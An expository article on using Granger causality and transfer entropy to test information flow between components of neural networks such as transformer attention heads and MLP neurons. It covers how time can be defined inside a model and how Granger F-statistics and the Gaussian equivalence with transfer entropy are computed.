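# Transfer Entropy and Granger Causality as Tests of Information Flow Between Components of a Neural Network

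## What do Granger causality and transfer entropy measure?

Granger causality and transfer entropy are statistics for directed dependence between signals recorded over time. Each measures how much the past of one signal, the source, improves the prediction of another, the target, beyond what the target's own past provides. The economist Clive Granger published Granger causality in 1969, and the physicist Thomas Schreiber published transfer entropy in 2000. Neuroscientists have applied both to brain recordings. A few researchers have also applied them to artificial neural networks, where the signals are the outputs of a network's internal parts.

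### Components, activations and the residual stream

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the coefficients of those steps, which are called weights. A component is any part of the computation whose output a researcher can record, such as a single neuron or a layer of neurons. Its activation is the number or vector it outputs for a given input.

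Most research on the inner workings of language models concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum of vectors that the network keeps separately for every token position. A series of blocks then adds to this sum. Each block has an attention layer, made up of several attention heads working side by side, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small network of neurons. Elhage and colleagues (2021), on the research site Transformer Circuits Thread, described both layers as "reading" from the residual stream, by taking a linear projection of it, and "writing" to it, by adding a projection of their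 result. In the notation of *From Concepts to Components* (2025), the stream after layer $l$ at one token position is

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

where $a_{l,h}$ is the vector that head $h$ adds and $m_l$ the vector that the MLP adds. The MLP's share splits further, into one additive term per neuron, and *Weight Patching* (2026) accordingly treats heads and single MLP neurons as the basic units of a transformer.

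A head reads the residual stream at the current token and all earlier ones, whereas an MLP reads it only at the current token. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the residual stream is therefore the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. A head in layer 3 cannot send its output directly to a head in layer 7. It adds a vector to a sum, and the later head receives that sum after every component in between has added to it. Almost any component could thus affect almost any later one, and the architecture does little to narrow down which ones do.

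Statistical measures require quantities that vary. A trained network's weights are fixed, and the same input produces the same activations (leaving aside the random choice of the next word), so the variation has to come from the inputs. *From Concepts to Components* writes a head's contribution as $a_{l,h}(p)$, a function of the input text $p$. If a researcher draws $p$ at random from a large collection of texts, $a_{l,h}(p)$ is a random variable with a mean, a variance and correlations with the activations of other components, all of which depend on the collection. For example, the contribution of a head that responds only to computer code will vary a lot across web pages and hardly at all across sonnets.

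### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures the uncertainty of a random variable by its entropy. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

which is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to record one draw of $X$. The conditional entropy $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $Y$. Mutual information is the difference that this knowledge makes, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$. Conditional mutual information is the same difference for someone who knows a third variable $Z$ from the start:

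$$I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) - H(X|Y,Z)$$

Suppose that three neurons each output 0 or 1. Neuron $Z$ outputs 1 only on inputs that contain computer code, which are half of all inputs. Neurons $X$ and $Y$ each agree with $Z$ on 90% of inputs, and their errors are independent of each other and of $Z$. Then $X$ is also 1 half the time, so $H(X)$ is 1 bit. Knowing $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$ to $H(X|Z) = 0.47$ bits, so the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is 0.53 bits. $X$ and $Y$ agree on 82% of inputs, and $I(X;Y)$ is 0.32 bits. A researcher who recorded only $X$ and $Y$ would correctly conclude that each helps to predict the other. But $I(X;Y|Z)$ is zero, because $Y$ provides no further information about $X$ once $Z$ is known.

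Mutual information has no direction, because $I(X;Y)$ always equals $I(Y;X)$. Granger and Schreiber both used order in time to distinguish a source from a target.

### Granger's definition

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, took up a suggestion by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and rested it on the assumption that the future cannot cause the past. His first version is very general. Let $U$ be all the information in the universe up to the previous moment. A series $Y$ causes a series $X$ if the best prediction of $X$ from $U$ has a smaller error variance than the best prediction from $U$ with $Y$ left out. Granger conceded that the use of $U$ was "completely unreal" and replaced it with whatever set of series the investigator has chosen to consider. With only two series in the set, $Y$ causes $X$ if

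$$\sigma^2(X \mid X^-, Y^-) < \sigma^2(X \mid X^-)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the prediction error and the minus sign marks the past of a series.

To make the definition testable, Granger used the best linear predictor, since the best predictor overall may be nonlinear in complicated ways. He called the result "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set". Because it concerns only the mean, the test will miss a source that affects the spread of the target but not its expected value. And if the set leaves out a third series that drives both of the others, the test can produce what Granger called spurious causality, much as the neurons $X$ and $Y$ above look connected when $Z$ is not recorded.

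In practice the comparison is between two regressions, which Ding, Chen and Bressler, in *Granger Causality*, set out for neuroscientists:

$$X_t = \sum_j a_j X_{t-j} + \varepsilon_t \qquad\qquad X_t = \sum_j a'_j X_{t-j} + \sum_j b_j Y_{t-j} + \varepsilon'_t$$

The first predicts the target from its own past and the second adds the past of the source. The usual measure of Granger causality is the logarithm of the ratio of their error variances,

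$$F_{Y\to X} = \ln\frac{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon_t)}{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon'_t)}$$

If the source adds nothing to the prediction, the variances are equal and the measure is zero. If the source cuts the error variance from 1.0 to 0.8, the measure is $\ln 1.25$, or about 0.22.

A later econometrics paper, *Granger causality*, states the underlying idea in terms of distributions rather than variances. A variable does not Granger-cause the remaining variables if deleting its history leaves their distribution unchanged. Schreiber's measure starts from a condition of this kind.

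### Schreiber's transfer entropy

When Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, took up the problem, researchers commonly looked for direction by computing the mutual information between one signal now and the other a moment ago. He objected that two signals can share information across a delay simply because they have a common history or respond to a common input. His remedy was to ask about transitions. Write $x_n^{(k)}$ for the last $k$ values of the target up to time $n$, and $y_n^{(l)}$ for the last $l$ values of the source. If no information passes from source to target, then

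$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_n^{(k)}) = p(x_{n+1} \mid x_n^{(k)}, y_n^{(l)})$$

so that the target's next value depends on its own past in the same way whatever the source has been doing. Transfer entropy measures how far this equation is from the truth:

$$T_{Y\to X} = \sum p(x_{n+1}, x_n^{(k)}, y_n^{(l)})\,\log\frac{p(x_{n+1} \mid x_n^{(k)}, y_n^{(l)})}{p(x_{n+1} \mid x_n^{(k)})}$$

The sum is the conditional mutual information $I(X_{n+1}; Y_n^{(l)} \mid X_n^{(k)})$, which is the information that the source's past and the target's next value share, given the target's past.

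The investigator chooses the history lengths $k$ and $l$. If $k$ is too short, the measure can include information that appears to come from the source but that the target's own earlier values would have supplied. Schreiber considered $l = k$ and $l = 1$ the natural options for the source and usually preferred the second because it requires less computation. Some studies, such as *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026), set both lengths to 1.

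Schreiber tested transfer entropy on simulated systems in which he knew the direction of influence. One was a lattice of 100 sites, each following a simple chaotic rule and receiving input only from its neighbour on one side. He recorded 10,000 steps at two adjacent sites for a range of coupling strengths. Delayed mutual information was larger in the true direction, but over much of the range it was also well above zero in the false direction. At a coupling of about 0.18, the lattice settled into a cycle of period two, so each site's own past predicted its next state and its neighbour added no information. Mutual information was still 1 bit, while transfer entropy was zero. Transfer entropy against the direction of the coupling was consistent with zero at every strength. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008), by Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya, contrasts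 the information that two elements statically share, which mutual information measures, with a source's effect on the target's change of state, which transfer entropy measures.

In Schreiber's third example, recordings from a sleeping patient with apnea, transfer entropy was larger from heart rate to breathing than from breathing to heart rate. Schreiber noted that the two signals could both be responding to a common external trigger. No choice of $k$ and $l$ would have settled whether they were, because that requires recording the trigger and conditioning on it.

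Set side by side, the two measures have the same construction. Transfer entropy is also a difference of conditional entropies,

$$T_{Y\to X} = H(X_{n+1} \mid X_n^{(k)}) - H(X_{n+1} \mid X_n^{(k)}, Y_n^{(l)})$$

with the source left out of the first term and included in the second, just as in Granger's pair of regressions. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, describe the parallel in two verbs: in Granger's case the source helps to predict the target, and in Schreiber's it helps to disambiguate it. Granger causality gauges the remaining uncertainty by the variance of a linear prediction error and transfer entropy gauges it by entropy, which registers dependence of any form. For Gaussian data the two agree up to a factor of 2.

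Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, applies the same kind of comparison to a whole sequence of $N$ steps. It is the sum $\sum_{n=1}^{N} I(X_n; Y_1,\ldots,Y_n \mid X_1,\ldots,X_{n-1})$. Unlike directed information, transfer entropy uses a history of limited length and leaves out the source's present value.

### Three meanings of "information flow"

Researchers often describe a positive result from any of these measures as information flowing from source to target. That description combines three separate claims, and in a neural network each can be true without the others.

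Granger causality and transfer entropy test only whether the source helps to predict the target. Suppose that a head in layer 2 and a head in layer 9 both respond to French text. Unless the conditioning set (the signals that the test holds fixed) already accounts for the language of the text, the earlier head's activation will predict the later head's, even if nothing that the earlier head wrote enters the later head's computation.

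A stronger claim is that altering the source changes the target. Barnett and colleagues state that a Granger-causal link is not the same as a physical one, and that only perturbing a system and observing the effects can identify its physical causal structure unambiguously. In a network, researchers perturb a component by ablation, which replaces its output with zero or an average, or by activation patching, which replaces it with the output recorded on a different input. A component can also influence the target without helping to predict it. One that outputs the same large vector on every input has zero entropy and can predict nothing, but removing it may disrupt every later layer.

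The remaining claim is that the source passes on information about a particular variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) call this variable the message in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*. Their motivating example is an experiment on how people recognise handheld tools, where the question was whether information about a tool's identity passes through the motor cortex before it reaches the area that recognises objects. Showing that the visual cortex influences the motor cortex would not answer that question, since the influence might concern something else. Venkatesh and colleagues object that Granger causality and transfer entropy contain no term for the message, so there is no direct way to tell what the influence these measures detect is about. In earlier work, they had found that the larger Granger influence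 can run opposite to the message's direction in some communication networks with feedback.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield argued in *Information Flows?* (2015) that transfer entropy does not measure information flow, because it attributes to a single source influences that cannot be located in any one variable. Suppose the target's past and the source's past are independent fair coin flips, and the target's next value is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither past alone gives any information about the next value, but together they determine it. Transfer entropy from the source is therefore 1 bit. It is doubtful that this bit came from the source, since it could equally be credited to the target's own past. The measure does support the more modest claim that adding the source's past improves prediction of the target's next value from chance to certainty.

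### Why use a test that needs only recordings?

Venkatesh and colleagues consider only observational measures, which researchers can compute from samples of the recorded variables, because interventions require the ability to change the system. Neuroscientists often lack that ability. Interpretability researchers with access to a model can usually overwrite any activation, so they need a different reason to use observational measures.

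The obvious advantage of these measures over ablation is that they require fewer runs of the model. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads and 507,904 pairs in which the source sits in an earlier layer than the target. One run per input records all the heads, and every pair can then be tested on the stored activations. Ablating the heads one at a time takes about a thousand further runs per input, and isolating the effect of one head on another, by blocking the routes through third components, can take a separate run for each pair. Half a million statistical tests also take compute, but they do not require running the model again. Recordings also describe the network in its ordinary operation, whereas an ablation may put it into a state that no real text would produce.

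Venkatesh and colleagues suggest applying their message-based measure to artificial networks, either to find the paths that carry the information separating two classes of input or to decide which parts of a trained network to prune. Granger causality and transfer entropy could serve as a filter. Researchers could run one of these tests, which take less computation than interventions, on all half a million pairs, and then intervene only on the few hundred that stand out.

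## What plays the part of time inside a network?

Transfer entropy and Granger causality both predict the present from the past, so the stored activations need an order in time. Brain recordings come with such an order. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transformer has no intrinsic time of this kind and permits several interpretations of it. Researchers can order activations by layer, by position in the text, by the steps of a network that runs in a loop, or by progress through training. The choice determines what counts as one observation, what the target's past consists of, and therefore which hypothesis a positive result supports.

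### Layer depth

An input passes through the layers in sequence, so depth is the obvious choice for time. The source is in an earlier layer than the target. The researcher records both activations on each input (a prompt, or one token position in it), and each pair is one observation. The hypothesis is that, across these inputs, the source's activation helps to predict the target's beyond what the conditioning set provides.

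That set should include the target's own past, but a head has none. Head 5 of layer 9 exists at layer 9 only, and layer 8 contains no earlier version of it. Researchers therefore have to choose a substitute. Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality*, a page in an online catalogue of methods for testing explanations of transformers, gives this condition for head $i$ to Granger-cause head $j$:

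$$\mathrm{Var}(A_j^{l+k} \mid A_j^{l+k-1}) > \mathrm{Var}(A_j^{l+k} \mid A_j^{l+k-1}, A_i^{l})$$

Here $A_j^{l}$ is the activation of head $j$ at layer $l$. The term that stands for the target's history, $A_j^{l+k-1}$, is the activation of the head with the same number in the layer below the target, which is a different head with different weights. Head numbers are arbitrary, because a layer adds up its heads' outputs and the sum does not depend on their order. Swapping heads 5 and 6 of layer 8, along with their weights, would not change what the network computes, but the test on head 5 of layer 9 would then condition on a different signal and could give a different result.

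Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* uses another substitute, the set $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$ of all components that could influence the target:

$$T_{X\to Y} = I(Y; X \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y) \setminus X)$$

This choice is easier to defend, but it gives up the idea of a past and leaves only a test of conditional dependence across repeated draws from a collection of texts. The residual stream entering the target's layer is another candidate, and it does have a value at every depth. If a researcher conditions on nothing, the formula reduces to mutual information.

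Depth also fixes the direction of influence in advance. In a single pass over a fixed text, a head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 9, but the reverse is impossible. For any one conditioning set $Z$, $I(Y;X|Z)$ equals $I(X;Y|Z)$, and if two heads' activations have a correlation of 0.6, each linearly explains 36% of the other's variance. A difference between $T_{X\to Y}$ and $T_{Y\to X}$ can therefore arise only because the researcher conditioned on different signals in the two directions. It is not evidence of directed flow, although Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy* treats it as such. Schreiber could check his measure against the false direction on his lattice, but a test along depth offers no such check. The wiring does rule out reverse influence, so the remaining alternatives to a real link are common causes and chance.

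A gap between layers also differs from an ordinary time delay. A head's output stays in the residual stream, so a head in layer 2 can affect one in layer 9 even if no component in between responds to it. A test that uses a lag of only one layer would miss that link.

### Token position

The order of tokens in a text can serve as time. A transformer applies the same attention head at every token, so the head's successive outputs form a series. Each token position is one observation, and the target's past consists of its own activations at earlier tokens. The hypothesis is that the source's activations at earlier tokens improve the prediction of the target's activation at the current token. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used token order as time, counting each newly generated token as one step. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats each pair of heads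 as a two-component system that moves from one step to the next.

Whether a positive result could reflect an influence depends on which activations the network uses to compute which others. Write $r_{l,t}$ for the residual stream after layer $l$ at token $t$, with $r_{0,t}$ the token's embedding. The output of head $h$ in layer $l$ is then

$$a_{l,h,t} = f_{l,h}(r_{l-1,1}, r_{l-1,2}, \ldots, r_{l-1,t})$$

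where the weights determine the function $f_{l,h}$. Everything on the right comes from lower layers, at the current token or an earlier one. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, describe this as a restriction of the standard design: a layer can access only the representations of lower layers, even though the network has already computed higher ones for the earlier tokens. Following the arrows gives the possible paths between heads.

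| Source and target | Same token | Later token, fixed text | Later token, during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower layer to higher layer | yes | yes, through attention | yes |
| Within one layer | no | no | yes, through the sampled token |
| Higher layer to lower layer | no | no | yes, through the sampled token |

In the middle row, where token position plays the part of time, a head's output at one token has no effect on the same head's output at the next while the model reads a fixed text. The earlier output still helps to predict the later one, because both respond to overlapping stretches of text. Conditioning on the target's past therefore removes some of this shared context, whereas in most time series it removes a real contribution of the past to the present.

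#### Influence with no lag

Suppose a head in layer 3 affects a head in layer 7 at the same token. Layer 7 is computed after layer 3, but both activations have the same token index $t$, so the lag between them is zero tokens. Transfer entropy with a lag of one token compares the target at $t$ with the source at $t-1$ and can miss the influence completely. If the source $X_t$ is an independent fair coin flip at every token and the target copies it, then $I(Y_t; X_{t-1} \mid Y_{t-1})$ is zero, while $I(Y_t; X_t \mid Y_{t-1})$ is 1 bit.

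Real activations often persist from one token to the next, in which case the lagged test can detect a dependence, but at the wrong lag. Suppose $X_t$ keeps its previous value with probability 0.9, and $Y_t$ copies $X_t$ with an error rate of 10%. The lagged transfer entropy is 0.12 bits, although nothing passes from any token to a later one. $X_{t-1}$ helps predict $Y_t$ only because it resembles $X_t$. Including $X_t$ in the test gives 0.33 bits, and $X_{t-1}$ adds nothing once we condition on $X_t$.

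Massey's directed information includes the source's present value. This is risky in ordinary time series because either of two simultaneous values could influence the other. In a transformer, influence within a token runs only from lower layers to higher ones, so a researcher can safely include the source's activation at the current token if the source is in a lower layer than the target. The source's activations at earlier tokens can be kept as separate terms for influence that travels through attention.

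#### The upper-to-lower control

While a language model reads a fixed text, no path leads from a higher layer at one token to a lower layer at the next. A test in that direction can still be expected to come out positive, because the model is trained to predict the next token. Its upper layers at token $t$ therefore hold information about token $t+1$, and its lower layers at $t+1$ respond strongly to whatever that token is. Suppose an upper-layer neuron is active on "Los" and raises the probability of "Angeles", and a lower-layer neuron responds to "Angeles". The upper neuron's activation predicts the lower neuron's activation one token later, while the lower neuron's own inactivity on "Los" does not. The test correctly finds that one activation predicts the other, but the upper neuron did not influence the lower one, because "Angeles" was already in the text.

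Such pairs make a useful negative control because the true effect is known to be zero. A researcher can run the procedure from upper to lower layers at a lag of one token and count the positives. If 30% of these pairs test positive, a similar rate in the upward direction is poor evidence of a real effect. The two rates need not match exactly, since next-token prediction creates a dependence that is particularly strong from upper to lower layers. The control covers only lagged tests, because an upper-to-lower test at the same token has the symmetry described above.

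During generation, however, the upper layers at token $t$ determine the probabilities from which the program samples token $t+1$, and the embedding of that token then enters the bottom of the network. Every layer at one step can thus affect every layer at the next. This influence passes only through the identity of the sampled token, which carries at most about 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000, and holding that token fixed blocks it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded heads during the generation of 100-token responses, so upper-to-lower influence is possible in their data and the control does not apply as it stands.

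If someone feeds a finished response back to the model as fixed text, the activations and any statistic computed from them are the same as in the original run, apart from rounding. But the upper layers helped choose each next token only in the original run, so one cannot tell from recordings alone whether the upper layers affected the tokens.

### A model with both kinds of link

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, model influence across tokens and dependence within a token together. Their variables are concepts within a single layer rather than heads or neurons. They build on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features out of a large learned set, which researchers then interpret by looking at the texts on which each feature is active. If $z_{t,i}$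 is the strength of concept $i$ at token $t$, the model is

$$z_{t,i} = \sum_{\tau}\sum_j B_{i,j,\tau}\, z_{t-\tau,j} + \sum_j M_{i,j}\, z_{t,j} + \epsilon_{t,i}$$

The coefficients $B$ describe the effects of concepts at earlier tokens, and $M$ describes effects within the same token. Without $M$, the model is a Granger regression with many predictors. Order in time can't determine the direction of effects within a token, so Song and colleagues assume that these links form no loops, which means that some ordering of the concepts makes $M$ strictly triangular. They also assume that the noise terms $\epsilon$ are independent and follow a Laplace distribution. Independent Gaussian noise of equal variance has the same distribution after any rotation of the axes, so it could not single out one set of concepts.

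In a simulated system of three variables, Song and colleagues recovered both matrices almost exactly, but they had supplied the order of the variables by imposing the triangular form on $M$. With up to 1,024 simulated variables, the correlation between true and recovered variables stayed at about 0.9.

They then trained the model on the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, on 50 million tokens of text, with lags of up to 20 tokens. They had to switch off the standard software's shuffling of activations before training to preserve the order of the tokens. In legal texts, the model linked a feature for "appeals" to a later feature for "affirmed". It also found links within a token, including one from a feature for months to a feature for full dates. That link had a coefficient of only 0.02, compared with 0.81 for a lagged link from adjectives of nationality to the nouns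 that follow them.

For comparison, Song and colleagues fitted a regression with only lagged terms to the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They scored each method by dividing the coefficient of one expected link by the standard deviation of all coefficients. Their model scored 19.95 on legal text and 2.66 on emails, while the regression scored 0.54 and 0.74. These gaps cannot be attributed only to modelling links within a token, because the two methods used different features. Song and colleagues' model also has a penalty that pushes most coefficients towards zero, which shrinks the standard deviation in the denominator.

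A larger problem is that Song and colleagues describe both matrices as "causal relations". All their concepts come from one layer and the text was fixed, so by the dependency graph, that layer's activation at "appeals" cannot affect its activation at "affirmed". The concept might also be present in lower layers and act from there through attention, but a recording from one layer cannot show this. The coefficients are better read as regularities of legal prose that the layer represents. Their equation would suit a study of influence between components if the variables came from several layers, and depth would then supply the ordering that $M$ needs.

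### Steps of a recurrent network

Recurrent networks fit the original definitions most closely. They process a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward, in the simplest case by

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

where $h_t$ holds the activations of the neurons at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input, and $W$ and $U$ are weights. One observation is one step. A neuron's past consists of its own earlier activations, and through its weight to itself that past can contribute directly to its present. The hypothesis is that the source neuron's earlier activations improve the prediction of the target's next activation.

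In a recurrent layer, the test can reveal the direction of influence between two neurons. The weight from neuron 1 to neuron 2 is separate from the weight in the other direction, and either may be zero, so a researcher can compare the test's result with both. The natural lag is one step, because a direct influence takes one step. Stacking recurrent layers brings back the problem of zero lag, because the upper layer usually receives the lower layer's output within the same step.

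Some transformers also have feedback. Fan and colleagues' Feedback Transformer makes all earlier representations available at each new token, so the lowest layer can use the highest-level representation of the past. *TransformerFAM* (2024) proposes feedback between intermediate layers. In architectures with such a path from upper to lower layers, a lagged test in that direction can detect a real influence, so it no longer serves as a negative control.

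### Training steps

Training can serve as a slower time axis, along which both the weights and the inputs change. In *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy*, Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024) recorded the activations of neurons in adjacent layers during training, once per training sample, and thresholded each activation to 0 or 1. Each observation is therefore the network's response to one sample, and the target neuron's past consists of its responses to earlier samples.

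Schreiber's formula, applied to such a series, relates the source's response to one sample to the target's response to the next. An ordinary feedforward network retains nothing between samples except the small change that training makes to its weights. The software usually shuffles the samples, so one input is also little help in predicting the next. A layer influences its neighbour within a single sample, which is again a lag of zero. A positive result at a lag of one could come from the weight updates or from a trend common to both neurons, since two series that drift together can appear to predict each other. Average activations change considerably during training, so Moldovan and colleagues adjusted their threshold as they went.

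To study learning, a researcher could save copies of the network at intervals during training and measure each component's average response to the same test inputs in every copy. The target's past would then be its responses in earlier copies, and the hypothesis would be that change in one component precedes change in another. These series would be short because each copy provides only one observation per component.

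### Measures between tokens or speakers

Some work on language models uses the same vocabulary for relations outside the network. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) applies directed information and Granger causality to tokens. Earlier tokens help predict the next one, and the paper equates next-token prediction with Granger causal inference. Such a result describes the sequence that enters and leaves the model and does not locate a link between two heads. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a trained transformer to recover the causal structure of the data it models, not the links between the transformer's own parts.

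*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses "semantic transfer entropy" to measure information flow between people in conversation. The measure is the difference between two log-probabilities that a language model assigns to one speaker's next message, one computed normally and the other with attention from that message to the other speaker's earlier messages masked. In 300 dialogues in which one person asked another to donate to charity, the average was 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction. The language model serves only as an instrument. Goodall and colleagues repeated their analyses with three different models, and the key findings held, as they should if the measure describes the conversation and not the model.

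## How is a Granger F-statistic computed from activations?

The F-statistic compares the errors of Granger's two regressions: the restricted one, which leaves the source out, and the full one, which includes it.

### From recordings to a p-value

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a neuron in layer 3 of a transformer helps to predict a neuron in layer 7. The researcher draws 400 prompts independently from a collection of texts and runs the model once on each. For each prompt $i$, the researcher records the layer-7 neuron's activation at the last token ($x_i$) and one token earlier ($h_i$), and the layer-3 neuron's activation at the last token ($y_i$). The earlier activation $h_i$ serves as the target's history. The source activation $y_i$ needs no lag because layer 3 affects layer 7 within a single token. Taking several tokens from each prompt would give more observations, but they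 would not be independent.

The two regressions are

$$x_i = \alpha + \beta h_i + e_i \qquad\qquad x_i = \alpha' + \beta' h_i + \gamma y_i + e'_i$$

Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the sum of the squared errors over all 400 prompts. The full regression can never have the larger RSS, because it could always set $\gamma$ to zero. Even a column of random numbers in place of $y_i$ would lower the RSS a little. The test therefore asks whether the drop is larger than chance would produce:

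$$F = \frac{(\mathrm{RSS}_{\text{restricted}} - \mathrm{RSS}_{\text{full}})/q}{\mathrm{RSS}_{\text{full}}/(n-k)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $q$ the number of source terms, and $k$ the number of coefficients in the full regression, including the intercept. The numerator is the drop in RSS per added predictor, and the denominator estimates the error variance. A useless predictor lowers the RSS by about one error variance on average, so $F$ is close to 1 when the source adds nothing.

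Say that the RSS is 400 without the source and 388 with it. There is one source term and the full regression has three coefficients, so

$$F = \frac{(400-388)/1}{388/397} = 12.3$$

If the source adds nothing and the errors are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, $F$ follows the F-distribution with 1 and 397 degrees of freedom. A value drawn from that distribution exceeds 3.9 in 5% of cases, and the p-value for 12.3 is about 0.0005. A researcher who chose this single pair in advance can clearly reject the hypothesis that the source adds nothing.

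### How large is the gain?

The source removed only 3% of the squared error. The log ratio of the error variances is $\ln(400/388) = 0.0305$. Authors also use the letter F for this measure, so a reported F may be either the log ratio or the F-statistic. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* and similar work also use the relative increase in error when the source is left out, here $12/388 = 0.0309$. The same paper notes that a measure of this kind has no factor for sample size, whereas the F-statistic does.

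Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) note in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* that the F-statistic and the log ratio are related by a monotonic transformation. They therefore rank pairs of components identically when the number of prompts and predictors is the same throughout. For a given reduction in error, however, $F$ grows with the number of prompts, while the log ratio stays the same. A 3% reduction gives an $F$ of 1.1 and a p-value of 0.29 on 40 prompts, but an $F$ of about 1,240 on 40,000 prompts. With 40,000 prompts, even a source that removes 0.01% of the error is significant at the 5% level. Because prompts are easy to collect, nearly any pair of components with some residual dependence can reach significance, and a study that reports only p-values omits the more useful number, the size of the reduction.

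That number is itself uncertain. In the example, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction in squared error runs from about 0.6% to 7%.

A small gain can also come from a source with a considerable effect. If the source is correlated with the history term, the restricted regression can already predict part of what the source contributes. For a linear system with one source and one target, *Correlation-induced suppression* derives

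$$G = R\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where $G$ is the relative increase in error, $R$ is the variance of the target's response to typical fluctuations of the source, divided by the noise variance, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the source and the target's previous value. With a correlation of 0.8, a $G$ of 0.031 corresponds to an $R$ of 0.086. In brain scans of ten people, the paper found that $G$ was 39.4% below $R$ when the regression conditioned only on the target's own past. Dividing by $1-\rho^2$ recovers $R$, but the correction becomes unreliable as the correlation approaches 1.

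### Why Granger causality is twice the transfer entropy for Gaussian data

Barnett and colleagues proved that if all the variables are jointly Gaussian, Granger causality equals twice the transfer entropy. The proof needs two facts. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance $\sigma^2$ and equals $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. And once the predictors are known, a jointly Gaussian target is still Gaussian, with a mean that is linear in the predictors and a variance that is the same whatever values they take. That variance is the error variance of the linear regression. The conditional entropies in the definition of transfer entropy therefore become

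$$T_{Y\to X} = \tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma^2_{\text{restricted}}) - \tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma^2_{\text{full}}) = \tfrac12\ln\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{restricted}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{full}}} = \tfrac12 F_{Y\to X}$$

In the example, transfer entropy is 0.0152 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), or 0.022 bits.

Estimating transfer entropy from covariances repeats the Granger test, so agreement between the two results is not extra evidence. The theorem does let researchers use the Granger measure's large-sample distribution for transfer entropy. Barnett and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that this distribution was known, while they knew of no such general result for transfer entropy. Nonlinear methods also offer no advantage on Gaussian data, since Barrett and colleagues showed that a stationary Gaussian autoregressive process has to be linear.

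Activations are often far from Gaussian. Many MLP neurons, for example, output values at or near zero on most inputs and large values on a few. When the data aren't Gaussian, transfer entropy and Granger causality can give very different results. In the coin-flip example from the first section, where the target's next value is 1 if the two pasts differ, transfer entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a binary target, but a linear regression detects no dependence because neither past is correlated with the next value.

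### Activations that are vectors

An attention head outputs a vector, so there is one regression per coordinate of the target and the errors have a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in place of a single variance. The econometrician John Geweke proposed in 1982 to compare the determinants of the two matrices:

$$F_{Y\to X} = \ln\frac{|\Sigma_{\text{restricted}}|}{|\Sigma_{\text{full}}|}$$

The determinant reflects the volume that the errors occupy. The alternative is the trace, which sums the error variances of the coordinates and is what least squares usually minimises. Barrett and colleagues compared the two and argued for the determinant.

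The most important reason here to use determinants rather than traces is that the log ratio of traces depends on the units of the target's coordinates. Suppose the target has two coordinates whose prediction errors are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 100, and including the source as a predictor halves the first variance and leaves the second unchanged. The log ratio of traces is $\ln(101/100.5) = 0.005$. If the researcher divides the second coordinate by 10 before the analysis, so that both variances start at 1, the log ratio of traces rises to $\ln(2/1.5) = 0.29$. The log ratio of determinants is 0.69 in both cases, and it stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the target's coordinates.

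This property is useful for attention heads. A head computes an internal vector, which an output matrix then maps into the residual stream. Multiplying the internal vector by any invertible matrix, and the output matrix by its inverse, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The coordinates of the internal vector are therefore arbitrary, and a trace measure computed from them depends on which coordinates training happened to produce.

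Barrett and colleagues give further reasons to use the determinant rather than the trace. For vector targets, the equivalence with transfer entropy holds only with determinants, because the entropy of a Gaussian vector depends on the determinant of its covariance matrix. The determinant also accounts for correlations between the errors of different coordinates, which the trace ignores. Geweke's measure, which uses determinants, also splits into a sum of ordinary one-dimensional Granger causalities. For a two-coordinate source and a one-dimensional target, it is the gain from adding the first coordinate to the regression plus the gain from then adding the second.

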